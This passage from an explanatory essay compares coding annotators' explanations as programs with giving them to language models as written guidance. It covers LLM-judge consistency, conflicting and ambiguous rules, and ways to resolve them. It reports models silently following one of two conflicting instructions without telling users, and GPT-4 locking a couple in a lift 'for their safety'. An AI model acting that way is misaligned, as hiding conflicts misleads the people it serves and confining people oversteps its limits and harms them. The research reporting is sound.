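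Dhaini and colleagues, who ran the experiment with swapped explanations described earlier, also compared explanations from different sources. They used GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models and Mistral-7B, all old by late 2026. For the prompt, they chose examples that the model had got wrong and added the correct answers. The explanations came from people, the model itself, or an outside model (GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini). The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models.

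| Task | No explanations | Model's own | People's | GPT-4o-mini's | o3-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| True/false expressions | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Judging causes | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| School mathematics | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

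Explanations from an outside model raised accuracy by more than 20 points on sarcasm and on true/false expressions, but had little effect or lowered it on the first two tasks. A model's own explanations lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that outside models are a practical substitute for human annotators. The evidence for this is thin, because human explanations existed only for the two tasks where no kind of explanation helped much, so their effect on sarcasm was not tested.

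Some of the large gains may also have come from the models' own reasoning, since the prompts with explanations asked the model for an explanation as well as an answer. On true/false expressions, asking for step-by-step reasoning without any examples raised accuracy from 51.6% to 80.6%. Models that already reason before answering might therefore gain less from such prompts.

Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether a model's own explanations work better if they are faithful to how the model reached its answer. They scored faithfulness with two measures. The first averages several checks, such as whether the model detects missing information when the important words are removed. The second rewrites the explanation to support another answer and checks whether the model's answer changes with it. Compared with explanations chosen at random, the most faithful ones raised average accuracy by 1.0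 point under the first measure and 0.9 under the second, while the least faithful ones lowered it by 3.5 and 4.1 points.

This apparent support for faithful explanations is modest and depends heavily on single tasks. With the second measure, the least faithful explanations lowered accuracy in mathematics by 38.3 points but raised it by an average of 2.8 points on the other five tasks. The two measures also conflicted on about half of the explanations. So faithfulness, at least as measured here, does not reliably predict which explanations will help.

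### One explanation used both ways

The annotator's reason "No, because it sounds like they're just co-workers" became a short Python function in the previous section. As text for a model to read, it might look like this (the policy is an invented example):

```
TASK
Decide whether the sentence suggests that two people are not married.

NOT MARRIED (-1)
- It sounds like they are just co-workers.

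NO DECISION (0)
- They work together but also seem to be a couple.
- Nothing suggests that they are just co-workers.

EXAMPLE
"Alice beat Bob in the annual office pool tournament."
Answer: -1
```

The next table applies both versions to four sentences. The function's output follows from its code. The last column shows the answers a good reader of the policy should give, not test results, though a current model would probably match them on such simple sentences.

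| Sentence | Function | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice beat Bob in the annual office pool tournament. | −1 | −1 |
| Priya and Tom work night shifts on the same ward. | 0 | −1 |
| A police officer asked Ann where Paul was. | −1 | 0 |
| Ann and Paul share an office and celebrated their wedding anniversary. | −1 | 0 |

The function misses Priya and Tom because the sentence contains none of its keywords. It gets both sentences about Ann and Paul wrong because of the bug and the missing exception mentioned earlier. A programmer could fix both mistakes quickly, but other sentences would cause new ones. The annotator's wording covers all four cases if the reader understands what co-workers are.

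A user experiment found a similar difference in coverage. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each person first labelled 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", then had 15 minutes with each of three systems. One learned from labels, one applied keyword rules, and one gave the person's written description to GPT-4. The GPT-4 system had the highest recall, and precision was similar for all three.

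However, participants found it hard to improve the descriptions. Recall and precision often stopped rising within the first five minutes, and some people started to write descriptions that resembled keyword rules. Participants found writing rules easiest when they wanted to remove comments on a specific topic or event, and labelling easiest when they recognised unwanted comments but couldn't say what made them unwanted.

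Compiling a longer text into rules can leave out whole parts of it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns company policies into checks on what an AI agent may do. Its compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of 8 sections of an airline's policy and 8 of 12 sections of a retailer's. If a clause doesn't become a rule, the system can't enforce it, and a test based on the compiled rules won't reveal the gap. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which also turns policies into rules, warns that context-dependent wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules.

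The function is much cheaper to run, because a model that reads the guidance must process it again for every input. Compiling the whole airline policy with a leading model cost only $1.02. For the 22,195 unlabelled pairs in the Spouse task, a 500-token policy would add about 11 million input tokens. If input cost $0.075 per million tokens, that would cost 83 cents, plus the cost of the sentences and the model's output. Time may matter more than money, since at 8.1 seconds each, the pairs would take about 50 hours to process one after another, although a company could process many at once.

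The function also gives the same answer every time, whereas a model may not. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had models judge whether AI agents had followed a safety policy. They ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, which should make the output as predictable as possible. Two runs of the same prompt gave different verdicts 0.7% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.8% with GPT-5.4-mini, and 6.3% with the more powerful GPT-5.6-sol.

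When Weng and colleagues moved the policy's exceptions to the front without changing their meaning, up to 9.1% more verdicts changed than in plain reruns, though GPT-5.6-sol showed no such increase. The rates are probably lower for ordinary content, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases. The models also responded to changes in the policy's meaning. Replacing a strict version with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe".

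### What the author can check in advance

Anyone who can read the co-workers function can be certain, for example, that it will never vote on a sentence that contains "wife". No amount of testing gives the same certainty about a model. Even if it answers 300 randomly chosen test sentences correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (with 95% confidence). After editing the guidance, the author has to test again, because even a rewording that keeps the meaning can change the answers.

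*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) translates written rules about who may access what into code, then checks the code for errors, compiles it and runs tests before anyone uses it. Translating the same text twice may produce different code, but the rules' author can keep the version that passed. These checks are most useful to someone who can judge the code and the tests. The professor may not be able to, and would learn more from a list of the emails that each method marks as important, which she can get with either method.

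Applying written guidance directly depends on the model understanding the text as its author meant it. *PROBE* (2026), a study of how AI agents follow policies, gives a reason to be cautious about assuming this. Two of its authors independently judged whether agents had violated four policies and disagreed on only one of 208 cases. The language model judging the same cases flagged 77% of them as violations, and its agreement with the two people was close to chance. People could evidently apply the policies consistently, so vague wording can't be the main explanation. *PROBE* also notes that fixed checks can miss real violations, which a better model might find.

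Direct reading seems better for the remark about co-workers, because the annotator was describing an impression that no short list of words captures, and an occasional wrong label among thousands does little damage. An airline that refunds tickets only within 24 hours of booking should code that condition, because the program can compare two times exactly and a customer can dispute the result. The same airline may also promise to be flexible with bereaved passengers. A model that reads the passenger's message would probably be more useful for applying that promise than a list of words for death.

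## What happens when explanations are vague, ambiguous or contradictory

Whether anyone notices a faulty explanation depends partly on the system that uses it. A language model given written guidance will usually return a label even when the guidance doesn't determine one. A parser may fail on the same wording, but its user can then check which explanations it rejected.

### Three faulty explanations for one inbox

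Suppose the professor who is teaching a program to recognise important emails gets this message from a student on a Wednesday: "My thesis chapter is due on Friday. Could you read it?" She labels it important and might give either of these reasons:

- "Important, because the deadline is soon." This is vague, because "soon" has no sharp limit.
- "Important, because it comes from a student and mentions a deadline or a reference letter." This is ambiguous. A request for a reference letter may count whoever sends it, or only if a student does.

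She then labels an automatic reminder about next month's seminar unimportant and writes, "Not important, because it is an automatic message." This reason is clear and fits its own example, but it contradicts the one about deadlines. *CLASH* (2026), which presents a system for finding contradictions in collections of policies, defines two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. An automatic warning that a grant report is due tomorrow falls under both of her reasons, and they require different labels.

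The table shows how each kind of system might handle a new email that exposes the fault. The scores depend on assumptions explained below.

| New email | Strict rules | Soft rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague needs a chapter in eight days (vague) | No rule, or an abstention | Match of 0.61 | Decides whether eight days is "soon" |
| A university wants a reference letter for a former student (ambiguous) | Abstention | Match of 0.1 or 1, depending on the reading | Picks a reading, or asks |
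| The grant office's system warns of a deadline tomorrow (contradictory) | One vote each way, merged into a 35% chance of "important" | "Important" | Follows one reason, and may mention the other |

BabbleLabble's grammar probably has no predicate for "soon", so the parser would reject the vague explanation, which anyone can see by checking the list of rejected explanations. If the grammar's designer makes "soon" mean "within three days", the rule runs but silently abstains on the colleague's email. The designer can't use the student's email to correct the limit, because any limit of two days or more gives the right answer for it. A soft rule handles "soon" more naturally. The Neural Module Teacher's distance formula, with days instead of words, gives 1 − ¼ × (5/4)² = 0.61, although the designer still has to choose the limit and the curve.

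Both readings of the ambiguous explanation are true of the student's email, so both pass the check against the labelled example. BabbleLabble would keep the narrower one because its coverage is lower. The Neural Execution Tree would keep the one its parser assigns the higher probability. Suppose the university's email scores 0.1 for coming from a student and 1 for mentioning a reference letter. With the soft "and" and "or" described earlier, the narrow reading scores 0.1 and the broad one scores 1. Soft matching doesn't help because the system chooses one reading before it calculates any score.

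Contradictions are easiest to see in a strict system, where the two rules cast opposite votes on the grant office's warning. If the label aggregator estimates that the deadline rule is right 75% of the time and the rule about automatic messages 85%, it combines their votes into a 35% chance that the warning is important. The final classifier trains on that number alone, so it has no record of the conflict. The Neural Execution Tree discards the conflict earlier, because it keeps only the rule with the highest score. If the deadline rule scores 1 and the other 0.9, it labels the email "important".

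Other systems with soft conditions have the same weakness. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) describes a program that sends questions to different models. A question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both scores pass the threshold of 0.5, so the program applies the mathematics rule, which has a higher priority. The program's checks don't flag the problem.

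### How often models mention a conflict

A language model could request clarification of "soon" or flag conflicting reasons. Recent experiments suggest that models often detect such problems but don't report them.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-size models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. On ordinary tasks, only 7% of responses stated that the roles were incompatible, and another 43% mentioned some tension. The other half didn't mention the conflict.

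In 45% of responses, the models followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of these still leaned to one side. Prompts that described each role separately made models more likely to answer for each in turn, while prompts that blended the two into one description made them more likely to take a side. Editing two conflicting rules into one smooth paragraph may therefore make the conflict harder to notice.

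Roles are much broader than labelling rules, but *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used concrete conflicting requirements, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was good at detecting such conflicts when asked, with an F1 of 87.3. But when asked to write the text, it told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o answered without mentioning any conflict in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts.

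The professor's conflict may be harder to detect than these because a deadline and an automatic sender are different types of requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was 74.6 for conflicts between different types and 92.7 for conflicts between requirements of the same type, such as two lengths. The benchmark also doesn't test vague words like "soon", because the annotators rewrote any conflict that depended on one, such as "brief" against "150–200 words".

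The rates can be even lower for AI agents. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), open models from the gpt-oss and Qwen families flagged a conflict in only 0.14% to 2.92% of the replies in which they chose one of the conflicting instructions. These figures exclude replies in which the agent took no action, many of which asked a question instead. A moderation model that has to return a single label has less opportunity to flag a conflict or ask a question.

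### Principles that models read differently

A principle can be read in several ways even when it doesn't conflict with another principle. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a virus lockdown, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe.

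The researchers then had five open models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 principles adapted from those Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85%. These rates sound worse than they are, because one differing verdict out of five is enough to count as a split. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict just 13% of the time, about half of the conversations would produce a split.

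Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company's models should behave. They generated over 300,000 requests in which two values conflict and compared the answers of twelve models, five of them from OpenAI. Three of the twelve then judged whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with the spec. One of these judges was OpenAI's o3, which therefore rated its own answers too. The majority of judges found that all five answers broke the spec in 0.7% of cases where the answers were similar, and in 9.7% of cases where they differed most. If five different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may not allow any answer. In some of these cases, the instruction to assume that users have good intentions conflicted with restrictions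 on risky information.

The judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 5,000 answers, and each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of them. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 judged the resulting curriculum compliant because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. The word "factual" is ambiguous here, since it can mean that every statement is true or that the whole gives a true picture.

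Newer models also differ in which parts of a policy they apply. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label, and when they did, they cited similar rules to justify it. The correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82 when their labels matched and 0.58 when they differed. For example, Gemma 4 labelled a crude insult aimed at Christ as intolerance because of its target, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it as rude because of its language. A rule's author could find both justifications consistent with the policy.

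### One person, several people and repeated runs

The same email may get conflicting labels because the professor changed her mind, a colleague has different standards, or a model applied the same guidance differently on another run.

There is least evidence about how consistently one person annotates over time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), an expert annotated each of several ancient myths three times, with five weeks to ten months between runs so that memory would have little effect. Three models each annotated the same texts ten times, with almost no time between runs. The study treats these as different kinds of reliability, which seems right, since a model's repeated runs can't show whether a person's standards have shifted. Results from one expert also can't show how much people in general change. The professor could find out how consistent she is by relabelling a few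 dozen emails after a month.

People can agree well overall and still disagree about difficult cases. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two researchers labelled the Bluesky posts independently, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two researchers also judged which model had made the better decision when Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed, and their agreement was only 0.27. When one model had labelled a post rude and the other safe, they agreed in just 40% of cases. Some drop was inevitable, because these were the hardest posts and the question had four possible answers. But someone writing a policy who saw only the 0.81 would underestimate the disagreement over rudeness.

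How consistently a model answers across repeated runs depends heavily on the task. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), models classifying arguments each gave the same label on all three runs for 81% to 89% of items. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases when it judged answers to open-ended questions. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also change the labels, and that taking a majority vote only partly stabilises them.

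This randomness can easily look like a difference of interpretation. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had models apply written principles to pairs of chatbot answers. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. Clifford and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the disagreement to different readings of the principles. But a single model agreed with itself on repeated runs only 80.5% of the time, so roughly 20 of the 28 points of disagreement between models would remain if each model were compared with itself.

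Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, separate indecision within readers from disagreement between them. Each reader answers whether a rule permits a case and whether it prohibits it. Only "permits" counts as 1, only "prohibits" as 0, and both or neither as 0.5. With x_k as reader k's score, x̄ as the average over ℓ readers and s² as the variance between them, the disagreement about a case is:

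d = 4x̄(1 − x̄) = (4/ℓ) Σ_k x_k(1 − x_k) + 4s²

The first term on the right measures indecision and the second measures disagreement. For the professor's inbox, readers could judge whether her explanation makes an email important, unimportant or neither. Suppose ten people judge the email about the chapter due in eight days. If none of them can tell whether that is "soon", every score is 0.5 and d is 1, all from indecision. If five are sure the email is important and five are sure it isn't, d is also 1, but all from disagreement. Defining "soon" would help the undecided readers, but it might not satisfy people who want different emails at the top of the inbox.

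### Checking rules against stored examples

Checking an explanation against its own example removes some wrong readings, but it doesn't remove any of the professor's three faults. A wider check would run each new rule on the examples for all earlier rules.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), which studies rules for AI-written code, shows why running the rules can work better than comparing their wording. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried five times to find the existing rule that conflicted with a new one about preserving data types, and both missed it every time. Rerunning a recorded input revealed the problem immediately, because the program produced an error where it had previously returned 29.75. This was only one conflict, though, and the models did better when the researchers wrote rules that deliberately opposed existing ones. One model found nine of those eleven conflicts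 and the other found five.

Stored examples reveal a conflict between two rules only if both rules apply to the same example. The student's email isn't automatic and the seminar reminder has no near deadline, so neither would reveal the professor's contradiction. But her inbox probably contains other automatic messages about deadlines. A program can run both rules on all her unlabelled emails and list the ones that get conflicting labels.

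### Rewriting rules and attaching cases

Rewriting a principle can remove nearly all disagreement about it. He, Nadeem and colleagues had a language model revise five principles. They then had a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply the principles using twelve ways of interpreting them, such as narrowly or broadly. They measured how much the verdicts varied by their average entropy, which is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. The principles are shortened here.

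| Original: a reply must | Entropy | Revised: a reply must | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy and property rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought and religion | 0.317 | contain nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.033 |
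| minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

Entropy would be 0.413 if eleven of twelve verdicts agreed in every conversation, so even the worst original was fairly consistent on average.

Most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning in these revisions. However, three of the revisions turn a duty into a ban. A literal reader could say that a soup recipe breaks the original principle because it doesn't oppose torture, but the recipe clearly satisfies the revised one because it doesn't promote torture. Agreement may have risen partly because almost any ordinary reply satisfies a ban. He, Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements need not match what the rule's author intended. For example, the professor could replace "soon" with "within three days" and get complete agreement on a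 rule that misses emails she wants to see.

A less drastic option is to leave the principle unchanged and specify how to interpret it. On five principles where the five models had disagreed most, giving them all the same method of interpretation generally reduced disagreement. How well each method worked depended on the principle, so an author would have to test several methods.

Clifford and colleagues rewrote principles using examples where the principles had succeeded and failed. They then applied the whole list in two ways, by having a language model read all the principles and by taking a simple majority vote over the principles' separate verdicts. Agreement between the two methods rose from 73.4% to 78.4% after the rewriting. But agreement between different models on which answer a principle favoured hardly changed, from 72.2% to 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell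 from 82.8% to 80.9%. The rewriting seems to have made the results depend less on how the principles are combined, without making different models interpret individual principles much more consistently.

Adding exceptions and details helped in the Bluesky tests. When Majumdar and colleagues supplied detailed rules along with the label definitions, models flagged roughly half as many posts, which brought them closer to the human labels, and F1 rose by up to 25%. For the best model, Gemini 3.5, attaching past decisions instead of detailed rules gave an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.60. The two scores are effectively tied, since they come from a random sample of 1,000 posts with only about 27 harmful ones. Attaching past decisions made the model 2.7 times as expensive to run.

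The choice of examples mattered more. Typical violations worked best, while past violations that closely resembled the post under review led models to flag too much. This is discouraging for attaching borderline cases, but the test may have been unfair, because a borderline case shows where a category ends only if the reader also sees similar cases outside it. The prompts contained ten violations for each label but only ten safe posts in total, and the safe posts weren't chosen for their resemblance to the new post.

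*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that relies on precedents alone. Each stored case that is similar enough to a new post counts as a vote for its own label, and moderators change the policy by relabelling cases. This avoids the problem that small changes in a policy's wording can change a model's decisions. But the result depends on a similarity score, and a moderator can't easily see why two posts count as similar.

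### Asking the author

Only the professor knows which meaning of her explanation she intended. Asking her "Does a request for a reference letter count if it doesn't come from a student?" would resolve the ambiguity.

Models seldom ask clarifying questions on their own. In *ConInstruct*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in another 9% it resolved the conflict itself and told the user. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask what the user means. The ambiguous questions had 4.3 meanings on average, so about two well-chosen yes/no questions would usually identify the right one. Neither study measures how much users' answers would improve a classifier.

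A general question is less useful for vague words. If the professor could define "soon", she might have done so already. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which the model invents edge cases and asks people to decide them. The professor could say whether an email about a deadline in eight days is important without defining "soon". If two days counts as soon and thirty days doesn't, about five such questions would locate the limit to the day. This assumes she has one limit for all deadlines. If she wants three days' notice of a meeting but three weeks' notice of a grant application, the questions would need to cover both.

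The experiment with YouTube filters supports this approach, since labelling suited people who couldn't say what made a comment unwanted. Wang and colleagues also found that writing rules gave people a stronger sense of transparency and control than writing prompts. A system could therefore start with borderline examples, propose a rule, and show the author which other emails the rule would label before applying it. For the ambiguous explanation, the most informative emails are those that would get different labels under the two readings, such as the university's request.

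Finding good borderline cases is harder when no program can list the possible readings. Dong and colleagues had 30 people judge how each of 20 university speech policies applied to 20 real controversies. They also had a language model invent cases and simulate readers with different backgrounds. Ranking the policies by ambiguity from the human judgments and from the simulated ones gave a correlation of 0.48. Asking a model to rate the ambiguity of the text directly worked much worse. In a separate test designed to mislead such ratings, the model ranked the policies in almost the reverse order. A model that works through concrete cases can thus help find emails worth showing to the professor, but a correlation of 0.48 is too low for its simulated readers to answer for her.

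### One label for people who disagree

Now suppose the professor shares the inbox with the department's administrator. The professor considers automatic messages unimportant, while the administrator considers every grant deadline important because the department could lose money. The label aggregator would again merge their votes on the grant office's warning into a figure such as 35%.

The two people disagree about what deserves their attention, but both know exactly what the email is, so that figure doesn't reflect uncertainty about a fact. The aggregator estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. If several colleagues share the professor's view, the administrator's rule will get a low accuracy estimate and lose weight, even if he applies his own standard perfectly. Adding more votes of the same kind would raise the aggregator's confidence, but the people would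 still disagree.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a similar objection to language models that must choose a label in a borderline case. The choice requires a value judgement, yet the label looks as if it followed directly from the written rule. People also lose a chance to reconsider the rule. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), which tests its approach on more than 193,000 model decisions about Reddit content, extends the objection to evaluation. When a model often disagrees with human moderators, a single agreement score can't show whether the model is making mistakes, the moderators have different standards, or the rules allow more than one decision.

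But someone often has to decide whether a post stays up, and postponing the decision leaves it up. A majority vote at least treats similar posts alike, which may be fairer than letting the outcome depend on which moderator is on duty.

Another option is to keep the rule vague enough for everyone to accept. Legislators sometimes do this to get a law passed, but Dong and colleagues found little sign that vagueness wins support in public discussions. In four online debates, more ambiguous proposals did not attract more agreement from opposing groups. In a British experiment, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the number of opponents hardly changed. These are correlations, and elected politicians may behave differently. A vague rule for the shared inbox would also leave the decision to whichever program or person applied it.

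A system can apply the majority's label but keep the individual votes, record that the rules disagreed, and show such cases to the people responsible. The professor and the administrator could then agree that a grant deadline within three days overrides the rule about automatic messages. The system would then label the grant office's warning important and still label the seminar reminder unimportant.
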